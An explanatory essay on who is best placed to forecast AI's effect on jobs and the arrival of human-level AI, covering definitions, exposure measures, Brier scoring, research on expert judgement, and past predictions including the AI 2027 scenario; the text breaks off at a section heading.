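# Who should forecast AI's effect on jobs and the arrival of human-level AI, and whether the public should worry

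## What is being forecast, who forecasts it and how a forecast is scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) and work come in two main kinds. Some give a date by which AI will match human ability across most kinds of thinking, and others estimate how many jobs AI will change or eliminate. Researchers, company executives, economists, government statisticians and competitive forecasters all publish them, and in recent years AI systems have begun to produce them too. The dates differ by decades and the job estimates by millions, but students choosing a degree and governments planning a budget still have to act on some view of what will happen.

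The people suited to forecast AI's effect on jobs and the arrival of human-level AI may not be the ones with a duty to do it. Who should make these forecasts, and whether the results should worry the public or occupy only specialists, depends on what exactly is being predicted and how anyone could tell a good forecast from a bad one.

### Capability, adoption and jobs

Public debate often treats three claims as one: that AI will be able to do a piece of work, that employers will use it for that work, and that the people who do it now will lose their jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US policy research organisation RAND, distinguishes three similar stages. First, a system with a given ability exists, usually inside the company that built it. Later, widely used products and workflows include it. Later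 still, its effects on productivity or the labour market become large enough to measure. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

The gaps between these stages can be long. In US manufacturing, factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, and OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But opening an account is a much smaller step than reorganising a firm, so ChatGPT's rapid uptake is weak evidence of how soon AI will affect jobs.

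Forecasters could agree entirely about what AI will be able to do and still publish very different employment forecasts. Two professional forecasters illustrate this on the *Software Developers* page of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. Adonis da Silva thinks AI could plausibly be superb at software development within two years without eliminating developers' roles. Nathan Metzger expects software development to be an early warning of mass job loss in other occupations, partly because developers have almost no legal protection.

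### What counts as human-level AI

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and the forecast date depends on which one is used. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues describe a stricter definition, which requires AI to equal the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another approach uses the psychology of intelligence to score AI systems on ten mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

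Surveys of AI researchers instead use a fixed definition, under which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This wording comes from the first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Grace, Stewart and colleagues used it again in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider when machines could do the work, not when they would be adopted.

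HLMI can also refer to a lower standard. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stands for "human-level machine intelligence", which machines reach when they collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They don't have to be cheaper than people, and they can fall short on just under a tenth of the tasks. A forecast of "HLMI by 2040" is therefore more likely to come true under this definition.

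Another survey term, full automation of labour, means the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, this should happen close to HLMI, but in the survey by Grace and colleagues, the date by which respondents gave it a 50% chance was about 70 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents may have been more cautious because they first had to think through four particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver. Some may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility. The RAND review lends some support to this second explanation, because in it Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment. If professional analysts can misread the question, some hurried respondents probably did too.

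Neither survey term is a forecast of unemployment, because a machine that could do a job may cost too much to install, face legal barriers or have no buyers.

### Exposure and displacement

Many headlines about jobs at risk rest on measures of exposure, meaning the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published such a measure, described in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines five existing datasets. Three rate how well AI's abilities match an occupation's work, for instance by whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The other two use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The bureau ranked 831 occupations within each dataset, took each occupation's median rank and sorted the occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure.

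An occupation in the "very high" exposure category is more exposed than most others, but the category doesn't measure how much of its work AI can do. The theoretical ratings also assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023, so they are well out of date. The bureau warns that the categories don't forecast employment, wages, adoption or the replacement of workers.

Web developers and customer service representatives show why the warning matters. Both are in the very high group, as the trade publication TechInformed points out, but the bureau projects that employment of web developers will grow by nearly 4% between 2025 and 2035, while employment of customer service representatives will fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs.

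A hypothetical example shows how employment can grow in a job exposed to AI. Suppose a website takes 100 hours to build, and AI halves the time needed for half of the work, so the site now takes 75 hours. If customers order the same number of websites, the industry needs a quarter fewer hours of labour. If lower prices lead them to order a third more, it needs the same hours as before, and if they order more than that, employment rises. Exposure measures the hours saved but not how customers respond, which determines whether employment rises or falls.

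Displacement is the loss of a job, or of hiring into it, because AI does the work. It is harder to establish than a fall in employment because the cause must be shown too. For example, the bureau projects that the number of telephone operators will shrink by nearly 28% by 2035, but it cites automated phone systems as the reason, and these are much older than today's AI. A combined count can also hide losses in some occupations. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* followed 18 occupations that the bureau had earlier picked out as exposed to AI. Their combined employment fell by only 0.2% in the year to May 2025, but by 1.6% without medical secretaries, whose numbers were growing with the healthcare sector.

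### Who makes the forecasts

The groups that publish forecasts include superforecasters, who are chosen for their measured accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. Specialist modellers at organisations such as Epoch AI and METR track computing power and AI test results and extend the trends. Official agencies include the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the bodies that prepare economic projections for government budgets.

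| Group | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | How the technology works and where past progress came from | Forecasting practice; knowledge of employers and labour markets |
| Company leaders | Unreleased systems and their own spending plans | Independence, since investors respond to their forecasts |
| Economists | How earlier technologies changed hiring, pay and output | A close view of coming systems; past cases of a technology this general |
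| Superforecasters | How to turn mixed evidence into careful probabilities | Technical depth; a record on events decades away |
| Specialist modellers | Detailed trends in computing power and AI performance | A proven link from those trends to general ability or to jobs |
| Official agencies | Employment by occupation over many years | A method suited to a sharp break with the past |
| AI systems | A very wide range of written material, at low cost per forecast | A long record; experience outside their data |
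| General public | Conditions in their own workplaces | Technical knowledge; feedback on earlier predictions |

There is often a reason to distrust forecasters who have inside knowledge. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours says that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but that they have been too optimistic and have money to raise. Ordinary AI researchers have less at stake, but Grace and colleagues concede that their survey respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

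The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes in the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026) that technology will progress about as it has in the past. It concedes that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster. The bureau makes this assumption because it has no data on how faster progress would affect one industry compared with another, and it regards any adjustment as highly speculative. That is a defensible choice for a statistical agency, but it means that the projection accompanying the best employment data largely sets aside much faster progress, the possibility people most want to know about.

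The groups overlap. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an exceptional record, has also studied AI in depth, so it has two of the strengths listed in the table. But as 80,000 Hours notes, people who choose to study AI closely are more likely to have already thought it important.

### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. It is most useful as a set of probabilities for different dates. In mid-2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system had a median of November 2030 and a range from March 2028 to October 2036. A headline giving only "2030" would leave out that range, which spans more than eight years. Metaculus also has conditional forecasts, which estimate what will follow if a given event happens. One is for the share of the US population that will be employed five years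 after AGI. The median was 39.7%, but the range was 17.7% to 55.6% and only 28 people had contributed.

How a question is asked can change the answer. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years under the first method and within 17 years under the second.

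Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives an 80% chance, about 80% should occur. A useful forecaster must also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. If half the events on a list happen, a person who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely.

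The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and a constant 50% always earns 0.25. Forecasters average the score over many questions. (Some publications add up the scores for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

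In an invented example, two forecasters estimate the chance that a company will halve its customer service staff by the end of next year. One says 80% and the other says 30%. If the company does so, the first forecaster scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it does not, their scores are 0.64 and 0.09.

The first forecaster did much better on this question, but may still be the worse forecaster. Suppose 30% was the right probability, given everything anyone could have known. The first forecaster, who said 80%, would still score better three times in ten. More questions reduce the role of luck. If both gave the same forecasts on ten independent questions like this one, the first forecaster would score better overall only if at least six of the events happened, which has about a 5% chance.

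That calculation assumes that the ten outcomes are independent, which is often untrue of questions about AI. A single unexpectedly strong model can settle a dozen questions about test scores in the same month, so a forecaster who got all twelve right may have correctly predicted only that such a model would appear.

### Why the arrival of human-level AI is hard to score

A Brier score requires agreement on whether the forecast event happened, and people may not agree on whether human-level AI has arrived. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported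 that he had already said so in March, in answer to a question that set the threshold for AGI at a company worth $1 billion. Few AI researchers accept that definition.

The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Scores on a single test can also vary with the software used. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. The organisers caution that even a full score would not prove AGI.

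Experts also disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates AGI to the arrival of models that could handle language. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, holds that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less material than today's models need. Someone who gave a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 would score 0.01 if Agüera y Arcas judged the outcome and 0.81 if Bach did.

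Forecasting sites write down in advance the conditions that will settle a question, so that it has a definite answer. Metaculus uses four for its general AI question, though the resulting question may not be the one people care about. 80,000 Hours objects that the conditions are too strict, because they include robotics, and too loose, because a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

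Nobody can yet score a forecast about the arrival of human-level AI in the 2040s, and the arrival will happen at most once, so there will never be a long run of similar cases to score. Employment is easier to count, but official projections of it are also hard to score. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes its figures as what would happen under stated assumptions, not as a forecast, and attaches no probabilities to them.

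In practice, forecasters are scored on near-term questions, such as next year's test results or the number of people in an occupation by a given date. Using those scores to decide whom to trust about human-level AI means assuming that skill over one or two years carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. Sarma and colleagues doubt that it reliably does.

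## When expert knowledge should make a forecaster better

Professional knowledge improves judgement a great deal in some occupations and hardly at all in others. Psychologists have studied why for decades, and their findings give some indication of whether AI researchers and economists should be good at forecasting their own subjects.

### Which experts judge well

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) set out to explain why decision researchers had repeatedly found experts making serious errors, while cognitive scientists had found them better than novices at almost everything. He argued that the two groups had studied different occupations. Decision researchers had looked mainly at work concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had looked mainly at subjects that stay the same, such as physics. He found that astronomers, test pilots, accountants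 and livestock judges performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did some parts of their work well and others badly.

In Shanteau's theory, knowledge, temperament, mental skills and good strategies are not enough. The task must also suit expert judgement. Six of his task conditions are set against the two kinds of forecast here:

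| Condition that favours experts | Forecasts of AI ability | Forecasts of employment |
|---|---|---|
| The subject stays the same | No: systems and methods change within months | Roughly, over a year or two |
| The judgement concerns things, not behaviour | Partly: investors and governments also affect progress | No: employers, customers and workers all make choices |
| The task repeats | Yes for test results; no for human-level AI | Yes for yearly changes; no for a technology this general |
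| Feedback is available | Within months for test results; none yet for human-level AI | Monthly, but the cause of a change is often unclear |
| The problem divides into parts | Partly: computing power, data and methods | Yes: tasks, adoption and demand |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | No: they dispute what counts as human-level AI | Mostly on job counts, less on AI's part in them |

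Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer dependable clues and the professional has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein had spent his studying the successes of people such as fire commanders. The two conditions are linked, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, because experience provides accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

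Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can detect a dangerous infection before blood tests do, because early signs exist and the nurses see many sick infants. Stock traders fail the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed it. Firefighters who face an unfamiliar kind of structural damage in a skyscraper fail the second. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people cannot reliably tell their skilled intuitions from their mistaken ones.

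### How AI and employment forecasts measure up

Some parts of AI development follow regular trends. The relationship between computing power, data and a model's performance has held up well, and Sarma and colleagues rate the trend in computing power as a robust signal. They give a low rating to specific dates for AGI, which have no track record and shift greatly with the assumptions behind them. An AI researcher therefore has useful evidence about next year's systems but little about when human-level AI will arrive.

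Employment is regular in a different way, because most occupations grow or shrink slowly, so this year's figure is a good guide to next year's. But that pattern may not hold if technology advances much faster, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics concedes about its own methods. Sarma and colleagues also give labour market projections a low rating.

Feedback on AI ability can arrive within months, when someone tests a new model. But AI researchers mostly get this feedback on their experiments. They get it on their forecasts only if they write down probabilities and check them later, which is not a normal part of the job. Economists receive employment figures every month but must work out for themselves what caused a change. They learn even more slowly from long projections, because in a forty-year career an economist could make and check only four ten-year projections one after another.

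Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environments" for situations that teach the wrong lesson. The example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, so he infected them himself.

People who work with AI can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Those tools are now well out of date, so the slowdown is poor evidence about current AI. But the programmers' mistake still shows that using AI at work doesn't guarantee an accurate sense of its effects.

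Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but a forecaster can follow an explicit rule instead, such as continuing a trend. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with those of statistical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the professionals in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Rules have an advantage where clues are weak, partly because they always produce the same result from the same evidence. But they also need enough similar past cases, and conditions stable enough that they won't soon become obsolete. Forecasts of next year's employment come much closer to meeting those requirements than forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

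### Tetlock's studies of political forecasting

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. He began collecting testable political and economic predictions from an increasingly wide range of experts. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that the experts were barely more accurate than random guesses. In long-term political forecasting, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

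Kahneman and Klein attribute this failure to the task, because they think large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. They observe that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

A later contest showed that forecasters can do better over shorter periods. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, launched a tournament to find the best ways of predicting geopolitical events, mostly about a year ahead or less. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, of the University of Pennsylvania, led a team called the Good Judgment Project, which selected superforecasters with no special knowledge of the subjects. Other participants included intelligence analysts with access to classified information. According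 to Big Think, the superforecasters beat the experts four years in a row.

Tetlock attributes the best forecasters' success largely to habits of thought. They think in probabilities, combine information from many sources, accept that they may be wrong and change their forecasts when the evidence changes. Experts may also have worse incentives, because bold predictions can attract attention and money. Some experts become too attached to a favourite theory.

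Four wins in a row are hard to explain as luck, but they are weaker evidence about AI researchers than they seem. Shanteau had already listed intelligence analysis among the occupations where experts perform poorly, so the superforecasters beat the kind of expert who should struggle under his theory. The contest also didn't test whether generalists can outdo specialists on technical questions, or on any questions about events decades away.

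Superforecasters are also far from perfect. Harford describes an accuracy index from ForecastBench, a project that compares human and AI forecasters. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and an ordinary person 62.8. A person could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. That corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary person and 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

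### Subject knowledge and forecasting practice

Sarma and colleagues describe the two leading candidates for forecasting human-level AI as having opposite strengths, since AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast. Kahneman and Klein would call the researchers' skill "fractionated", meaning they are skilled at some of the tasks people ask of them but not others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. 80,000 Hours points out that a person can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field.

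Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group. Measuring the right weights would require a set of forecasts of human-level AI with known outcomes, and none exists. Past predictions are little help, since Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 of them and could not distinguish experts' forecasts from non-experts'.

The choice of weights can change the combined forecast a great deal. Suppose AI researchers give human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and superforecasters give it 10%. Giving the researchers four-fifths of the weight produces a forecast of 34%, while giving the superforecasters four-fifths produces 16%. A government might well prepare differently for those two figures, but no evidence yet shows which is better.

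Proven forecasters also disagree about when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours compares two groups of them that used the same definition of AGI. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave it a 25% chance of arriving by the late 2040s, while Samotsvety's 2023 forecast implied the same chance by about 2029. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so the gap could reflect new evidence as well as Samotsvety's greater knowledge of AI or the kind of person who joins the group.

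### Forecasting outside one's own field

Experts who forecast AI's effect on jobs are also tempted to make claims about subjects they haven't studied. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) describes people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack the necessary evidence or skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel prize in chemistry and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Medical researchers tested it and found that it lacked the benefits he claimed.

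An AI scientist who forecasts mass unemployment risks a similar mistake. The scientist may know that a system can do an accountant's tasks, but not how firms will reorganise or how customers will respond to lower prices. An economist who assumes that AI will improve only slowly is making a technical forecast, and may not notice because the assumption is just one input to an economic model.

One reply is that no single field covers these questions. Ballantyne himself calls a question "hybridized" when a reliable answer takes evidence or skills from several fields. One example is the cause of the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. AI's effect on jobs is another, because it involves at least computer science, economics and knowledge of particular occupations. 80,000 Hours takes a similar view of when AGI will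 arrive. It reviewed forecasts from company leaders, AI researchers, Metaculus, superforecasters and Samotsvety, and concluded that there are only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

If every forecaster is partly an outsider, being an outsider can't disqualify anyone, though it is a reason for less confidence. Ballantyne thinks people may often investigate questions in another field even when they shouldn't hold confident opinions about them. They can also learn more about the field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when scientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion. He studied enough of the science to assess the claim. Levy and Varley add in *Mind the guardrails* that justified trespassers must know how and to whom to defer. For instance, an AI scientist forecasting employment could start from labour economists' estimates of adoption and demand and explain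 any departure from them.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

A layperson who can't assess the technical evidence may still be able to assess the experts. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) listed five fallible clues: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them. These clues are not equally useful for forecasts about AI.

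Arguments are a weak test, because laypeople usually can't check the technical premises. Goldman suggests watching whether experts answer each other's objections in a debate, since one who answers them all probably knows more than one who doesn't. But he warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* raises a broader doubt about whether successfully picking the more reliable expert would dependably give a layperson a better-justified opinion.

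Credentials don't help much either. A degree in computer science or economics covers only part of the knowledge required, and there is no established qualification in forecasting human-level AI. Superforecaster status is more relevant, but it reflects skill at shorter-term, mostly political questions.

Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Readers have a similar reason to discount forecasts by AI company leaders, though these leaders' record on recent progress shows that an interest doesn't make a forecast wrong. Goldman also warns that a whole field can share a bias, such as overstating its results to attract funding, and that outsiders will find this harder to detect.

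Agreement among experts is useful only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let H be the claim that human-level AI will arrive by 2035. On learning that expert X believes H, a reader should multiply the odds of H by:

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

If expert Y believes it too, the reader should multiply the odds again by:

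P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

Suppose X would believe H with 80% probability if H were true and 40% if it were false. Learning that X believes H then doubles the odds of H, which raises a reader's initial 50% to 67%. If Y is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, Y's belief doubles the odds again and the probability rises to 80%. If Y copies X, Y's belief adds no evidence and the probability stays at 67%, however many more people copy X.

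David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule and argues that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers arguably deserve some weight, since a person may choose carefully whom to follow, but a hundred followers provide much weaker evidence than a hundred separate investigations.

Forecasts about AI are often far from independent. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, also worked on *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, so treating the two as entirely separate opinions partly counts him twice. All five groups reviewed by 80,000 Hours had moved their estimates earlier in recent years. That agreement is more informative because the groups differ in knowledge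 and interests, although they were reacting to many of the same new models.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson can use them because some claims that only a specialist can assess today will later be obvious to everyone. In his example, ordinary people in 2000 can't work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, a reader can check last year's forecasts of AI test results or of employment in an occupation without understanding how the forecasters made them. If a forecaster has published only a date for human-level AI, the reader has nothing to check until then.

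## What AI researchers and company leaders predicted, and what happened

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared dates given by experts and non-experts, and found that the experts' dates were much like everyone else's. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single year and calculated how many years ahead it was. Many of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, a pattern that Sarma and colleagues also mention.

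Shanteau's conditions help explain why expertise made so little difference. Nobody had feedback on earlier estimates, so researchers and journalists alike had to guess. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, describes "Platt's law", the observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. That is a comfortable guess because it is soon enough to interest an audience but far enough off that nobody asks which line of research will succeed, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

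Armstrong and Sotala's comparison weakens the case for preferring a date just because an AI researcher chose it. It doesn't prove the experts wrong, since many of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012.

### Well-known predictions

Individual predictions are easier to judge if they have clear wording and a deadline. The table below includes verdicts from two collections of such predictions, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and *2025 in AI predictions*.

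| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1965 | Machines will be capable of "any work a man can do" within 20 years | 1985 | Wrong |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, so training of new ones should stop | 2021 | Wrong about the need for radiologists |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
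| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | False "in the relevant sense", according to *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2030 | Open |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI will probably arrive during the current US presidential term | January 2029 | Open |

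Simon was wrong even though he had the mix of knowledge that these forecasts seem to need. He helped write some of the first AI programs and later won the Nobel prize in economics.

Hinton's prediction combined a claim about ability with advice about jobs. AI Forecast Ledger tests the advice by checking whether demand for radiologists or the number of them fell. Between 2014 and 2023 the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. A medical student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have passed up a secure career. But those figures don't show whether AI reads scans better than radiologists do, which is the claim Hinton gave a date for. He added at the time that it might take ten years.

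Altman's prediction is hard to score because he said "may", so strictly it would have been true even if no agent had done any useful work in 2025. He also didn't say how large a change in a company's output would be material. Readers could have checked whether he was right if he had given a probability and a measurable threshold.

Amodei gave a number but didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. *2025 in AI predictions* rejects the number of lines as a measure. A programmer might have AI write nine of every ten lines and still spend most of the day deciding what to build and finding mistakes, so the claim could come true by that measure without much effect on programmers' jobs.

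Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs has until 2030 to come true. So far, the overall figures show little sign of it. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output. That doesn't refute Amodei, because his time range allows for a late and sudden change. But his claim has the same weakness as Altman's prediction, since Amodei said only that AI "could" do this.

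### Why famous predictions are a biased sample

Bold predictions are much more likely than cautious ones to become famous, so the table does not show that AI experts are always too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger, for example, collects what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it had settled five of them and marked one correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* also found that most of the predictions about 2025 had overestimated progress, and warned that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive soon.

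An invented example shows how much selective quotation can distort a profession's record. Suppose 1,000 researchers predict when AI will pass some test, and their answers are spread evenly over the years 2026 to 2045. AI passes at the end of 2035, so the group as a whole was about right. But if journalists quoted only the 50 researchers who said 2026, because that was the most exciting answer, the public would remember only predictions that were nine years too early.

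Deadlines add a second bias. If someone predicts that something will happen this year, we can tell by the end of the year whether they were wrong. A prediction that it is 30 years away can be proved wrong in the first few years only if it happens in that time. A list of settled predictions will therefore contain many failures by optimists and few by sceptics, at least until something arrives earlier than the sceptics predicted.

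In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. *2025 in AI predictions* counts the forecast as false. But AI solved one of the problems in September 2026, less than a year after the deadline, so McLau was much closer than a typical AI researcher, who expected it to take decades. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, thought world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Todd counts him among the few people who foresaw the progress, and notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks he had helped to choose.

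A fairer test of company leaders would include their less quotable forecasts. Todd judges the leaders only slightly too optimistic as a group, because what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

### AI 2027 and its yearly scoring

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over programming and then AI research, with superhuman systems following soon afterwards. Its length and detail give readers more to check than a single quotation does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the forecast with Lifland, Alexander and two others, and they have continued to compare it with what has happened since.

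In their 2026 review, they estimated that reality had moved at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The range depends on which measures they include and how they combine them. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after publication would take 27 to 34 months. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, although many readers had thought it extreme.

Some individual predictions were far from the overall pace. The authors expected the biggest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. They expected AI to automate coding in early 2026, and they think that prediction held up well. They expected Chinese developers to be about six months behind, and by one measure the gap was about four months. But they expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which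 it had not visibly done. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown at all by the survey measure they chose.

The authors chose the measures and graded themselves, so the results call for some caution. One of the slower measures is how much AI speeds up AI research. The authors now think this speed-up was smaller in early 2025 than they had first estimated, so part of the apparent delay comes from a mistaken starting point. More importantly, the scenario's most disputed claim is that progress will accelerate sharply once AI does most AI research. Its accuracy up to mid-2026 is good evidence about the run-up to that stage but much weaker evidence about what follows.

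The scenario's title also led many people to think its authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. In fact 2027 was their modal date, meaning the single most likely year, but their median date was later. The median is the point by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
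| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | 100% |

The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 80% chance that 2027 is the wrong year. The median is often later than the mode because human-level AI can't arrive much earlier than now but could arrive much later. The mode is a reasonable choice for a scenario, which needs one storyline, but a poor one for a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare.

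The authors have moved their dates in both directions. In April 2025 their rough median for a "superhuman coder", an AI better than a leading company's best engineer and much faster and cheaper, was 2028. Later that year their new model, with Lifland's settings, gave May 2031 for an "automated coder", a slightly easier milestone. In 2026 the group's estimates moved a little earlier again. Lifland's model in early 2025 had given the end of 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he chose 2030, partly to allow for errors he hadn't thought of. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

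It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes. Forecasters should worry more if their dates keep moving in the same direction, because they could have predicted the next change and made it already. The authors' forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. This makes them harder to score, because if a government slowed development, a late arrival wouldn't count against them.

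Accuracy over a single year may not show whose long-term forecast is better. In a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025, the combined forecast was about right on AI test scores, too low on revenue and too high on public attention, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI soon did about as well as people who expected it much later. If the two groups make similar forecasts for the next year and disagree only about later years, even several rounds of scoring may not show which group is more accurate.

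### Surveys of AI researchers

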